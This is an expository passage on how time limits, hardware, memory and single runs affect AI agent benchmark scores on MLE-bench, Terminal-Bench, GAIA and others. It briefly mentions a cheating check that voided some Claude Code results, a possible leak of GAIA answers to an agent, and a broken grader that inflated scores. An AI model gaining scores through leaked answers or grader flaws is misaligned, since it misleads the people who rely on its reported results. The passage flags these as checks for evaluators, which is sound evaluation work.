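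Converting hours to equivalent GPU time can change which side of a comparison seems to have the advantage. *ML-Master* (2025) tested its agent for 12 hours on an A100 and called this setup slightly inferior to MLE-bench's, which allows 24 hours on an A10. The agent had half the hours, but an A100 is about 2.5 times as fast as an A10, so 12 hours on it equal about 30 hours on an A10. On another benchmark, PostTrainBench, Chen and colleagues ran Pro² Agent for 24 hours on an A100 and compared it with agents that had 10 hours on an H100. Pro² Agent had more than twice as much time to think and write code, while the other agents could do up to a quarter more GPU work.

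These conversions are rough because peak speed matters only while the GPU is busy. ScienceFlow's devices were mostly idle, and a faster GPU doesn't shorten the wait for the LLM's reply. The conversions also ignore memory, although a model that doesn't fit in an A10's 24 GB may train easily on a GPU with more memory.

ScienceFlow used no GPU on eight of the 75 competitions and two GPUs on only six. Its developers estimate that a limit of one GPU per competition would have reduced the medal rate from 70.2% to 63.6%. The estimate subtracts six, five and four medals from the three runs, as if the agent would have lost every medal it won with two GPUs. This is probably too pessimistic. Even if everything had taken twice as long on one GPU, the average time to a first medal would still have been under 24 hours in four of the six competitions, though by less than half an hour in three of those four.

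An agent also has to know how to use the hardware. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 9.1 ± 1.0% of competitions when it had no GPU, 8.7 ± 0.5% when it had one and 10.2 ± 2.0% when it had two. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. This result is too old to show what current agents can do with more hardware.

### Longer timeouts on Terminal-Bench

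Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks have a definite end, so it is easier to tell whether an agent failed or just ran out of time. *The Resolution Hypothesis* tested this on ten tasks from version 2.1, whose original limits ranged from 15 to 30 minutes. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 16,000 attempts, with a two-hour limit on each. The researchers then scored the same attempts under shorter limits by counting any that took longer as failures.

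Under the original time limits, the agent succeeded in 39.7% of attempts. The rate rose to 45.2% with twice the original time, 48.1% with three times, 49.1% with four times and 49.2% with the full two hours. Tripling the limits therefore produced 8.4 of the 9.5 percentage points gained.

Two tasks account for most of the gain. The success rate rose from 4.8% to 41.4% on path-tracing-reverse and from 23.2% to 62.4% on rstan-to-pystan. Both involve compiling or rendering that can take longer than the original limit. Each is a tenth of the test, so together they added 7.6 of the 9.5 points. The other eight tasks gained about 2.4 points on average.

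The calculation may overstate the effect of the original timeouts. If an agent solved the task in minute 14 but kept checking its work until minute 16, the attempt counts as a failure under a 15-minute limit. An agent told about the limit might have stopped sooner.

A longer time limit can raise scores without changing the gaps between them. Across 100 sets of written instructions for the agent, the best set's advantage, beyond what luck would produce, stayed between 3.2 and 3.4 points at every limit. But all 100 sets used the same model, and agents that work at different speeds could gain very different amounts from extra time. For example, the Codex scaffold's lead of about 20 points over Terminus-2 mostly disappeared with more time.

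### Anthropic's memory and CPU experiment

Memory and CPU limits can stop an agent too. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how the cluster enforced the limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and CPU for each task. Anthropic's cluster reserved that amount for the container and killed the container as soon as it used more, so even a brief spike in memory could end an attempt. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

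Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1×) to no limit at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. It gives error rates for three of the settings:

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| 3× the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (*p* = 0.40) |
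| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

From 1× to 3×, the extra resources prevented crashes but didn't clearly raise the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond 3×, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, that would leave more than 2 points of the gain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents being able to use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests.

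On the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some LLMs start by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other LLMs implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. The memory limit can therefore determine which LLM succeeds, even if both could solve the task with enough memory. Memory also made a clear difference on rstan-to-pystan, one of the two tasks that gained most from longer timeouts.

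The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and increasing the memory up to fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's other models also did better on Terminal-Bench with more resources, though by varying amounts. The company hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

Anthropic advises benchmark developers to specify both a guaranteed resource allocation for each task and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in use, but narrow enough that agents score about the same at either level. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors by nearly two-thirds while keeping scores about the same.

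This is good advice, but whether results look "about the same" depends on how many attempts the developers make. A small pilot is so noisy that it could show no clear difference between 1× and unlimited resources, which would seem to justify almost any limit. Developers should decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept and run enough attempts to detect it.

Anthropic also suggests treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the setups are documented and match. This threshold is a rule of thumb from one company's experiments, mainly on one benchmark. The right threshold could be higher for MLE-bench, where memory ranges from 120 to 512 GB across entries and some runs have ended because memory ran out.

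### Should speed count?

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and CPU than agents were likely to need, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. The strongest models rarely or never reached the resulting eight-hour limit, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the time it took varied a lot.

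Limits this loose help separate an agent's ability from the speed of its server and machine. If almost no runs time out, a team with a slower provider or an older GPU should get about the same score. But a loose limit also gives the same score to equally good solutions that took ten minutes and seven hours, and users may care about the difference. *TML-Bench* uses short limits because producing a decent solution quickly and improving it over time are different abilities.

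Froger and colleagues make speed part of the task in Gaia2, where the simulated world keeps changing while the model generates its response. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to message some colleagues about who will order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. An agent that takes five minutes to plan the right action can fail because it acts too late.

This can reverse a ranking. The scores below come from Meta's Gaia2 leaderboard and are averages of three runs.

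| Model | Overall score | Score on time-sensitive scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 34.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 18.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 5.8% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 scored higher overall but lower on time-sensitive scenarios. At high effort, it passed none of these scenarios in three runs, while GPT-4o, which is far weaker overall, passed some. GPT-5 at high effort still ranks first because time-sensitive scenarios are only one of the seven categories in the overall score.

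The time-sensitive score depends on both the model and the servers that run it. If OpenAI ran GPT-5 on faster hardware, the model could pass more scenarios without being any better at planning. The score is still suitable for someone choosing a service to handle cab bookings, because they will get the same servers. Researchers comparing the models themselves also need the response times to tell slow servers from long reasoning.

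A time limit can be loose enough not to affect scores only if the task has an end. GAIA questions and most Terminal-Bench tasks have one, so it is usually best to set a generous limit and report the time separately. The exception is a task with a real deadline, as in the cab scenario. An MLE-bench agent can nearly always train another model, so any affordable limit will affect its score. Researchers should give all the agents in a comparison the same hours and hardware, and look at how their scores change over time.

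### Plotting the score against time

A score-against-time curve shows whether the ranking depends on the time limit. On MLE-bench, the harness can produce this curve without extra agent runs by saving the agent's current best submission every hour and grading the copies after the run, so the agent never sees the results. Chan and colleagues did this for their 100-hour experiment and found that the number of medals sometimes fell from one hour to the next because AIDE had replaced a good submission with one that only looked better on its validation data.

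The curve should include those drops, since a user who stopped the agent then would have got the worse submission. Some researchers plot the best test score so far, which can never fall. This favours agents that are bad at choosing among their own solutions. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, an agent that made independent attempts lost 6.8 percentile points by choosing its final submission on validation scores instead of test scores, while Malena, which works in one long session, lost 1.9.

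The curves of score against time can cross, or at least change slope. The independent attempts started strongly but then slowed down, possibly because some competitions require improving an existing solution. An agent that slows down like this compares better with others in a 4-hour test than in a 24-hour one. In the ScienceIDE tests described earlier, Astra led early in the hour but Fable finished ahead.

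A curve can also show a difference that doesn't appear in the final score. *ScienceFlow* tested a version of its agent that couldn't return to earlier saved states. On a competition to classify toxic comments, the median time to the first medal rose from 2.1 to 5.2 hours. Both versions get the same credit for that medal in a 24-hour test, but with a 4-hour limit the restricted version would usually miss it.

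Like the budget curves described earlier, a 24-hour curve only estimates what a 4-hour test would find, because an agent that knows its time limit may plan for it. Malena's prompt states the limit, so with four hours instead of 24 it might train a smaller model and submit it sooner. *ScienceFlow* therefore describes its 35 medals by hour 4 as a reconstruction from logs, not the result of a 4-hour test. If a claim depends on a short limit, researchers have to rerun the agents with that limit.

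## What a single long run can show

Running all 75 MLE-bench competitions with three seeds and a 24-hour limit per attempt takes up to 5,400 machine-hours, or 225 days on one machine. GAIA needs much less machine time, but the model calls can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $140 and a maximum of $2,829 across 32 GAIA runs. Many teams therefore run each agent only once.

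### Who reports single runs

Kapoor and colleagues ran most agents on HAL only once because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. Three runs of everything would have cost about $120,000 instead of $40,000. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the Online Mind2Web tests because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Providers' spending limits were also an obstacle. Even on its highest tier, Anthropic allowed only $5,000 a month by default.

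On GAIA, cost is a weaker reason for running each agent only once. The *GAIA Benchmark* page lists one run for each of its 23 entries. Those runs cost $7,327 in total, and three Claude Opus runs account for 61% of that. The ten cheapest entries cost $349 together, so two more runs of each would have cost about $700. Repeating the Claude Opus 4 run in the generalist scaffold, which had a suspiciously low score, would have cost $273.

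Fu and colleagues ran their seven BenchAgent systems only once on GAIA but three times on ten other benchmarks. They don't give a reason, but it may have been the number of tokens GAIA requires. One pass of all seven systems used about 910 million tokens on GAIA, compared with 720 million on the other ten benchmarks combined.

In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) compared their agent Praxist with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the 75 competitions in MLE-bench. All of Praxist's results came from one campaign, and Claude Code's came from one pass. Praxist, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, won 60 medals, including 49 golds. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, won 55 medals, including 34 golds. The model calls cost $3,054 for Praxist and the equivalent of $38,370 for Claude Code, so two more passes of Claude Code alone would have cost about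 $77,000. Each agent could run up to eight single-GPU experiments at once, with a limit of 24 hours on 70 competitions and 36 hours on the other five, or up to 14,880 GPU-hours per pass. Li and colleagues state that their medal rates come from single passes and don't estimate variance.

### Claims that one run supports

One successful run is enough to prove that an agent can succeed at a task, provided the logs show that it followed the rules. For example, a single gold medal in a competition where no agent had won a medal before proves that an agent can win gold there.

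One success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. If an agent succeeds in all of *n* independent attempts, the lower 95% limit on its success probability is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 5% after one attempt, 55% after five and 74% after ten. A single failure is equally weak evidence, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time will fail about once in 20 attempts.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks in business software, shows how much a model's score can vary between runs. On one expense-reimbursement task, scored from 0 to 1, Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while Gemini scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third. The first run alone would put Qwen far ahead of Gemini, but the third would put it far behind. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs, so the first run alone would not distinguish it from Gemini.

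A whole benchmark averages out much of this variation, so a large enough gap between two agents can be convincing after one run each. With one run each, the gap has to exceed 1.96 × σ√2 to be significant at the 5% level, where σ is again the run-to-run standard deviation. With the values of σ from earlier sections, the thresholds are:

| Benchmark | σ (points) | Smallest significant gap | Tasks |
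|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 165 questions | 2.0 | 5.5 points | 10 questions |
| MLE-bench, 75 competitions | 3.4 | 9.4 points | 8 medals |
| MLE-bench Lite, 22 competitions | 7.4 | 20.5 points | 5 medals |

These thresholds apply to the observed gap. The true gap must be about 40% larger than the threshold for single runs to detect it 80% of the time.

Praxist's lead of five medals over Claude Code is below the threshold for MLE-bench. Claude Code also has no score on five competitions after a check for cheating. If it had won medals in all five, the two agents would have tied at 60.

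The lead of 15 gold medals is much harder to attribute to luck. Even if each agent had a 50% chance of gold in every competition, which is the noisiest case, the gap of 20 percentage points would be 2.4 standard errors. The missing scores could not erase the lead either, since five more golds for Claude Code would leave it ten behind.

But Li and colleagues counted the highest-scoring official attempt that passed their integrity check in each competition. If they ranked those attempts by the benchmark's own test score, that choice alone could add several medals. In the experiments described earlier, choosing by test score added 9 to 13 points. Repeating the whole campaign under the same rule wouldn't remove this advantage, because it is systematic.

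One run is usually enough to compare costs. In Princeton's GAIA tests, an agent's use of resources on a single question varied by at most 62% of the average. If costs on MLE-bench varied that much, the total over 75 similar competitions would vary by only about 7%. Praxist cost a twelfth as much as Claude Code. Chance can't explain that difference, although the models' prices can explain much of it.

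### Testing BenchAgent's GAIA result

In BenchAgent's single GAIA run with GPT-4.1, the multi-agent workflow Jarvis answered 77 of 165 questions correctly and the single agent, Core, answered 62. The gap is 15 questions, or 9.1 points. If the two systems had answered separate random samples of questions, its standard error would be:

√(0.467 × 0.533/165 + 0.376 × 0.624/165) = 0.054, or 5.4 points

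The gap is then 1.7 standard errors, with a *p*-value of about 0.09, so it isn't significant. This test is too strict, though, because both systems answered the same questions.

A paired test uses the number of questions only Jarvis got right and the number only Core got right. Fu and colleagues don't give those counts, but they do give them for Jarvis and ChatEval, another of the workflows. On 163 shared questions, Jarvis alone was right on 33 and ChatEval alone on 18. The gap is 15 questions, the same as between Jarvis and Core, and its standard error is √51 = 7.1 questions, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors. If Jarvis and Core differed on about as many questions, their gap would also be about 2.1 standard errors.

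For a claim about these 165 questions only, run-to-run noise is the only relevant uncertainty. Earlier estimates of σ for one GAIA run range from 1.7 to 2.8 points, so the gap between Jarvis and Core is 2.3 to 3.8 standard errors. Jarvis therefore probably answers more of these questions correctly than Core when both use GPT-4.1.

Fu and colleagues compared six workflows with Core, and Jarvis stands out because it scored highest of the six, which weakens this result a little. Correcting for six comparisons raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.6 standard errors. The gap still exceeds this threshold unless the noise (σ) is above about 2.4 points, near the high end of the range.

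The result also didn't hold with another model. In a single run with Qwen3-32B, Core got 51 questions right and Jarvis got 43, and all six workflows scored below Core. On the ten other benchmarks, which had three runs each, Jarvis was 7 points behind Core even with GPT-4.1. This one GAIA score is not a good reason to choose Jarvis for general use.

Fu and colleagues also ran Claude Code with GPT-4.1 on the same questions, and it got 110 right. Its lead over Jarvis is 33 questions, or 3.7 unpaired standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But Claude Code had its own tools and limits, and one run can't show how much of the lead came from them and how much from its design. Oddly, it also scored lower on Level 1 (60%) than on Level 2 (70%) or Level 3 (69%), while all seven BenchAgent systems did best on Level 1. The surviving logs are incomplete and record only three web searches,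 and the agent read its questions from local files. Someone should check whether those files also contained GAIA's public answers before anyone relies on this score.

### When a run produces something that researchers then test

Some long runs produce an *artifact*, such as a prompt, a library of written skills or new scaffold code, which an agent then uses on a benchmark. The model stays the same. A typical method has a language model propose a change to the artifact, tests the agent with that change on some tasks, and keeps the change if the score goes up.

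The final score then depends on luck at two points. One run of the method may happen to produce a better artifact than another, and the same artifact may score higher in one test than in the next. *The Resolution Hypothesis* separates the two:

variance of a reported score = τ² + σ²

Here τ² is the variance in true quality between artifacts from independent runs, and σ² is the variance between repeated tests of one artifact. If researchers test the artifact *M* times and average the results, the average has variance τ² + σ²/*M*. More tests shrink only the second term, so researchers have to run the whole method again and get a new artifact to reduce the first.

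In the study, the artifacts that the method Trace2Skill produced with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench had an estimated τ of 0 and a σ of 4.1 points, so averaging 16 tests would cut the standard deviation from 4.1 to 1.0. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the method GEPA with GPT-5.4 nano had a τ of 7.4 and a σ of 2.9, so averaging 16 tests would cut the standard deviation only from 7.9 to 7.4.

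The study covered seven methods, six models and four benchmarks. The researchers ran each method at least eight times in each setting they tested and evaluated every artifact 8 or 16 times, for a total of 1,030 runs and over 2.1 million test attempts. They compared 341 pairs of setups that used the same model and benchmark. In 217 pairs, the gap between the long-run averages was smaller than one standard deviation of the difference between two single runs.

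The median margin of 3.4 points mentioned earlier comes from the study's survey of nine papers. Only six of the 171 results in the survey averaged several runs, and none had an error bar. The table shows how many runs per method are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point gap. It also shows how often the method with the best long-run average would score highest if four methods were each run once.

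| Benchmark | Runs needed, one test each | Runs needed, many tests each | Single run picks the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 | 3 | 33% |

Guessing would pick the best of the four methods 25% of the time. Single runs pick it most often on ALFWorld. Detecting a 3.4-point gap there takes many runs, but the methods differ by more than that. With GPT-5.4 nano, their averages range from 43.0% to 60.6%. On Terminal-Bench, single runs pick the best method 33% of the time. This matters less to someone who just wants a good method, because the four are nearly equal there, but it is a serious problem for a paper whose main claim is that its method is the best.

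A long run's own record of progress can be misleading for the same reason. The researchers retested every intermediate artifact from 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, eight times per task. During the runs, scores on the validation tasks had appeared to rise by 6.9 to 9.0 points. In the new tests, the changes ranged from a 0.4-point gain to a 3.2-point drop. The methods had kept changes that got lucky scores, then compared the next changes with those.

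A large gain can hold up across repeated runs and still come largely from a flaw in the grader. In SpreadsheetBench, the released grader treated every formula cell as empty. With that grader, the original agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 35.3% and the best evolved artifacts scored 73.7%, a 38-point lead that more runs would only have confirmed. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent to write plain values instead of formulas, raised the original agent's score to 75.2%. With a repaired grader, the original agent scored 69.4% without that sentence, and the evolved artifacts' lead shrank to 6 points.

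On MLE-bench, the artifact is the submission file, and grading it again adds no information because all the variation comes from producing it. ML-Master 2.0 uses a library of lessons from 407 competitions. If all its runs used the same library, their results measure how well that library works, but not how well another library built the same way would work.

Training results also vary from run to run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment that fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and found substantial differences between the resulting models. Running one trained model on GAIA eight times doesn't measure that variation.

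### The case for single runs

There is a good statistical argument for running each task once. Mustahsan and colleagues add up the two kinds of variance described earlier, from the choice of questions and from run noise, for *n* questions with *T* attempts each:

variance = between-question variance/*n* + within-question variance/(*nT*)

With a fixed total number of attempts, *nT* is constant, so only the first term depends on how researchers divide those attempts among questions, and it is smallest when *n* is as large as possible. If the between-question variance is five times the within-question variance, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 questions and four attempts each than with 10 questions and 40 attempts each. With 400 questions and one attempt each, it is 47% lower than with 100 questions.

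Mustahsan and colleagues point out that the argument applies only while there are questions left to attempt. GAIA has 165 public questions and MLE-bench has 75 competitions. Once an agent has attempted them all, the only way to reduce the variance further is to run it again.

The formula also describes one agent's score, while most papers compare two agents. In a paired comparison, run-to-run noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Running each agent twice halves the variance from that noise. Adding more tasks will not average out a lucky prompt or an outage that affects every task.

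Defenders of single runs can also argue that compute is scarce and better spent on more models and benchmarks than on repeated runs. The HAL results partly support this. In 36 comparisons of the same agent at lower and higher reasoning effort, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy 21 times. Any one of those comparisons could be wrong, but together they are good evidence that higher effort doesn't bring a large benefit everywhere. The broad set of tests also revealed gaps of more than 40 GAIA questions between scaffolds. Single runs can't settle which of two neighbouring entries is better, even though leaderboards encourage that comparison.

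### Cheaper designs

A team that can afford only one full run can still estimate its noise by **repeating a random subset**. If an agent solves a question with probability *p*, two attempts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Let *d* be the fraction of repeated questions on which the two attempts disagree. The standard deviation of a full run over *N* questions is then about:

σ ≈ √(*d*/(2*N*))

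If a team repeats 50 of GAIA's 165 questions and gets different results on 8, *d* is 0.16 and σ is about 2.2 points (95% interval roughly 1.6 to 2.9). At the median cost of $140 per run, the repeats cost about $42. On MLE-bench, repeating 25 competitions takes up to 600 machine-hours, instead of 1,800 for a full repeat. The estimate assumes tasks are independent, so it is best to do the repeats on another day and check whether the scores moved together.

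Running **fewer tasks more times** is useful for measuring reliability. Take the agent from the earlier example, which always gets 60 questions right, always gets 60 wrong and has a 50% chance on each of the other 45. With 165 attempts, it could answer all 165 questions once or a random 33 questions five times each. Run noise is 2.0 points either way, but uncertainty from the choice of questions rises from 3.3 to 7.4 points with the smaller set. The repeated runs do, however, let the team estimate how often the agent gets a question right all five times, which a single pass can't show.

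**Stopping rules** save money when one agent is clearly better, but researchers have to fix them in advance. If two equally good agents get up to five runs each, and a researcher tests for a difference after every run and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding is about 14% instead of 5%. A simple remedy is a stricter threshold at every look. For three planned looks, it is 2.29 standard errors instead of 1.96, which gives these minimum gaps:

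| Stop after | GAIA (σ = 2.0) | MLE-bench (σ = 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| One run each | 6.5 points | 11.0 points |
| Two runs each | 4.6 points | 7.8 points |
| Three runs each | 3.7 points | 6.4 points |

Under this rule, Praxist's 6.7-point medal lead would have had to hold up over three runs, while a comparison with a 15-point gap could have stopped after one.

Other tests allow a researcher to check the results after every task and stop at any time. *The Resolution Hypothesis* cites one called PACE, for deciding whether a self-improving agent should accept a change. In a simple test of this type, the researcher starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets 30% of the current total on agent A whenever only one of two agents solves a task. The total is multiplied by 1.3 if A solved the task and by 0.7 if B did. If the agents are equally good, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most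 5%, so reaching 20 is evidence that A is better.

This flexibility makes the test less sensitive. With Jarvis's 33 wins and 18 losses against ChatEval, the researcher would end with 1.3³³ × 0.7¹⁸ = 9.4 units, well short of 20, although the same result is borderline significant in an ordinary paired test.

**Reduced task sets** drop the tasks that help least in ranking agents, such as those that nearly all agents solve or nearly all fail. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks across seven benchmarks. On GAIA, it left 82 of 165 questions and saved a median of $70 per run.

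On GAIA, rankings from the smaller sets had an average rank correlation of 0.946 with the full rankings. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.938, so the filter added little there. It helped more on Online Mind2Web, where the filtered sets averaged 0.921 and the random ones 0.808. The full rankings came mostly from single runs and included agents with very different scores. A high correlation over such a wide range doesn't mean that the smaller set can separate agents with similar scores.

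The money saved by dropping GAIA questions can pay for a second run of the other 82. In the best case, where both agents would always get the same results on the dropped questions, the second run would halve the noise variance of a comparison, and the two runs together would cost about as much as one full run. Scores on the reduced set aren't comparable with ordinary GAIA scores, so a paper should use them only to rank agents.

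The filter needs results from about five to ten agents on the full benchmark. At GAIA's median costs, a team that had to pay for those runs would break even after 10 to 20 more agents. HAL has already published results for each question, so a new team can skip that expense. The filter doesn't suit every benchmark. Only 4 of the 65 scientific programming tasks in SciCode fell within the range. Ndzomga didn't test MLE-bench, but the grading reports on its leaderboard contain the data needed to try it.

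### When one seed is acceptable

A single-seed result is acceptable if the claim is only that a result is possible, that one agent costs far less than another, or that a gap is well above the noise. To claim a gap, the team should set the threshold before the run, using σ from a similar agent or from repeated runs on a subset of the benchmark, and should set it higher when comparing several agents. The paper should label the score "one run" and omit any ± value that a reader could mistake for variation between runs.

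It also has to be the only run, or one that the team picked before seeing any scores. A team that reports the best of four runs should also report the other three, along with any runs it abandoned because they were going badly.

The conclusion should hold even if the missing tasks had the results least favorable to it. Praxist's lead in gold medals meets this test, but its lead in total medals doesn't. Someone should also read the logs of surprising successes and failures, since a large gap is as likely to come from a leaked answer or a broken tool as from a better agent.

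If a single run produces a prompt, a skill library or a trained model, the result can support a claim about that artifact but not about the method that produced it. Testing the artifact several times usually takes little compute compared with producing it, so there is rarely a good reason to test it only once.

Finally, the team should publish the result for every task and the exact settings. Another team can then run a paired test against its own agent, or add a second seed without rerunning the first.
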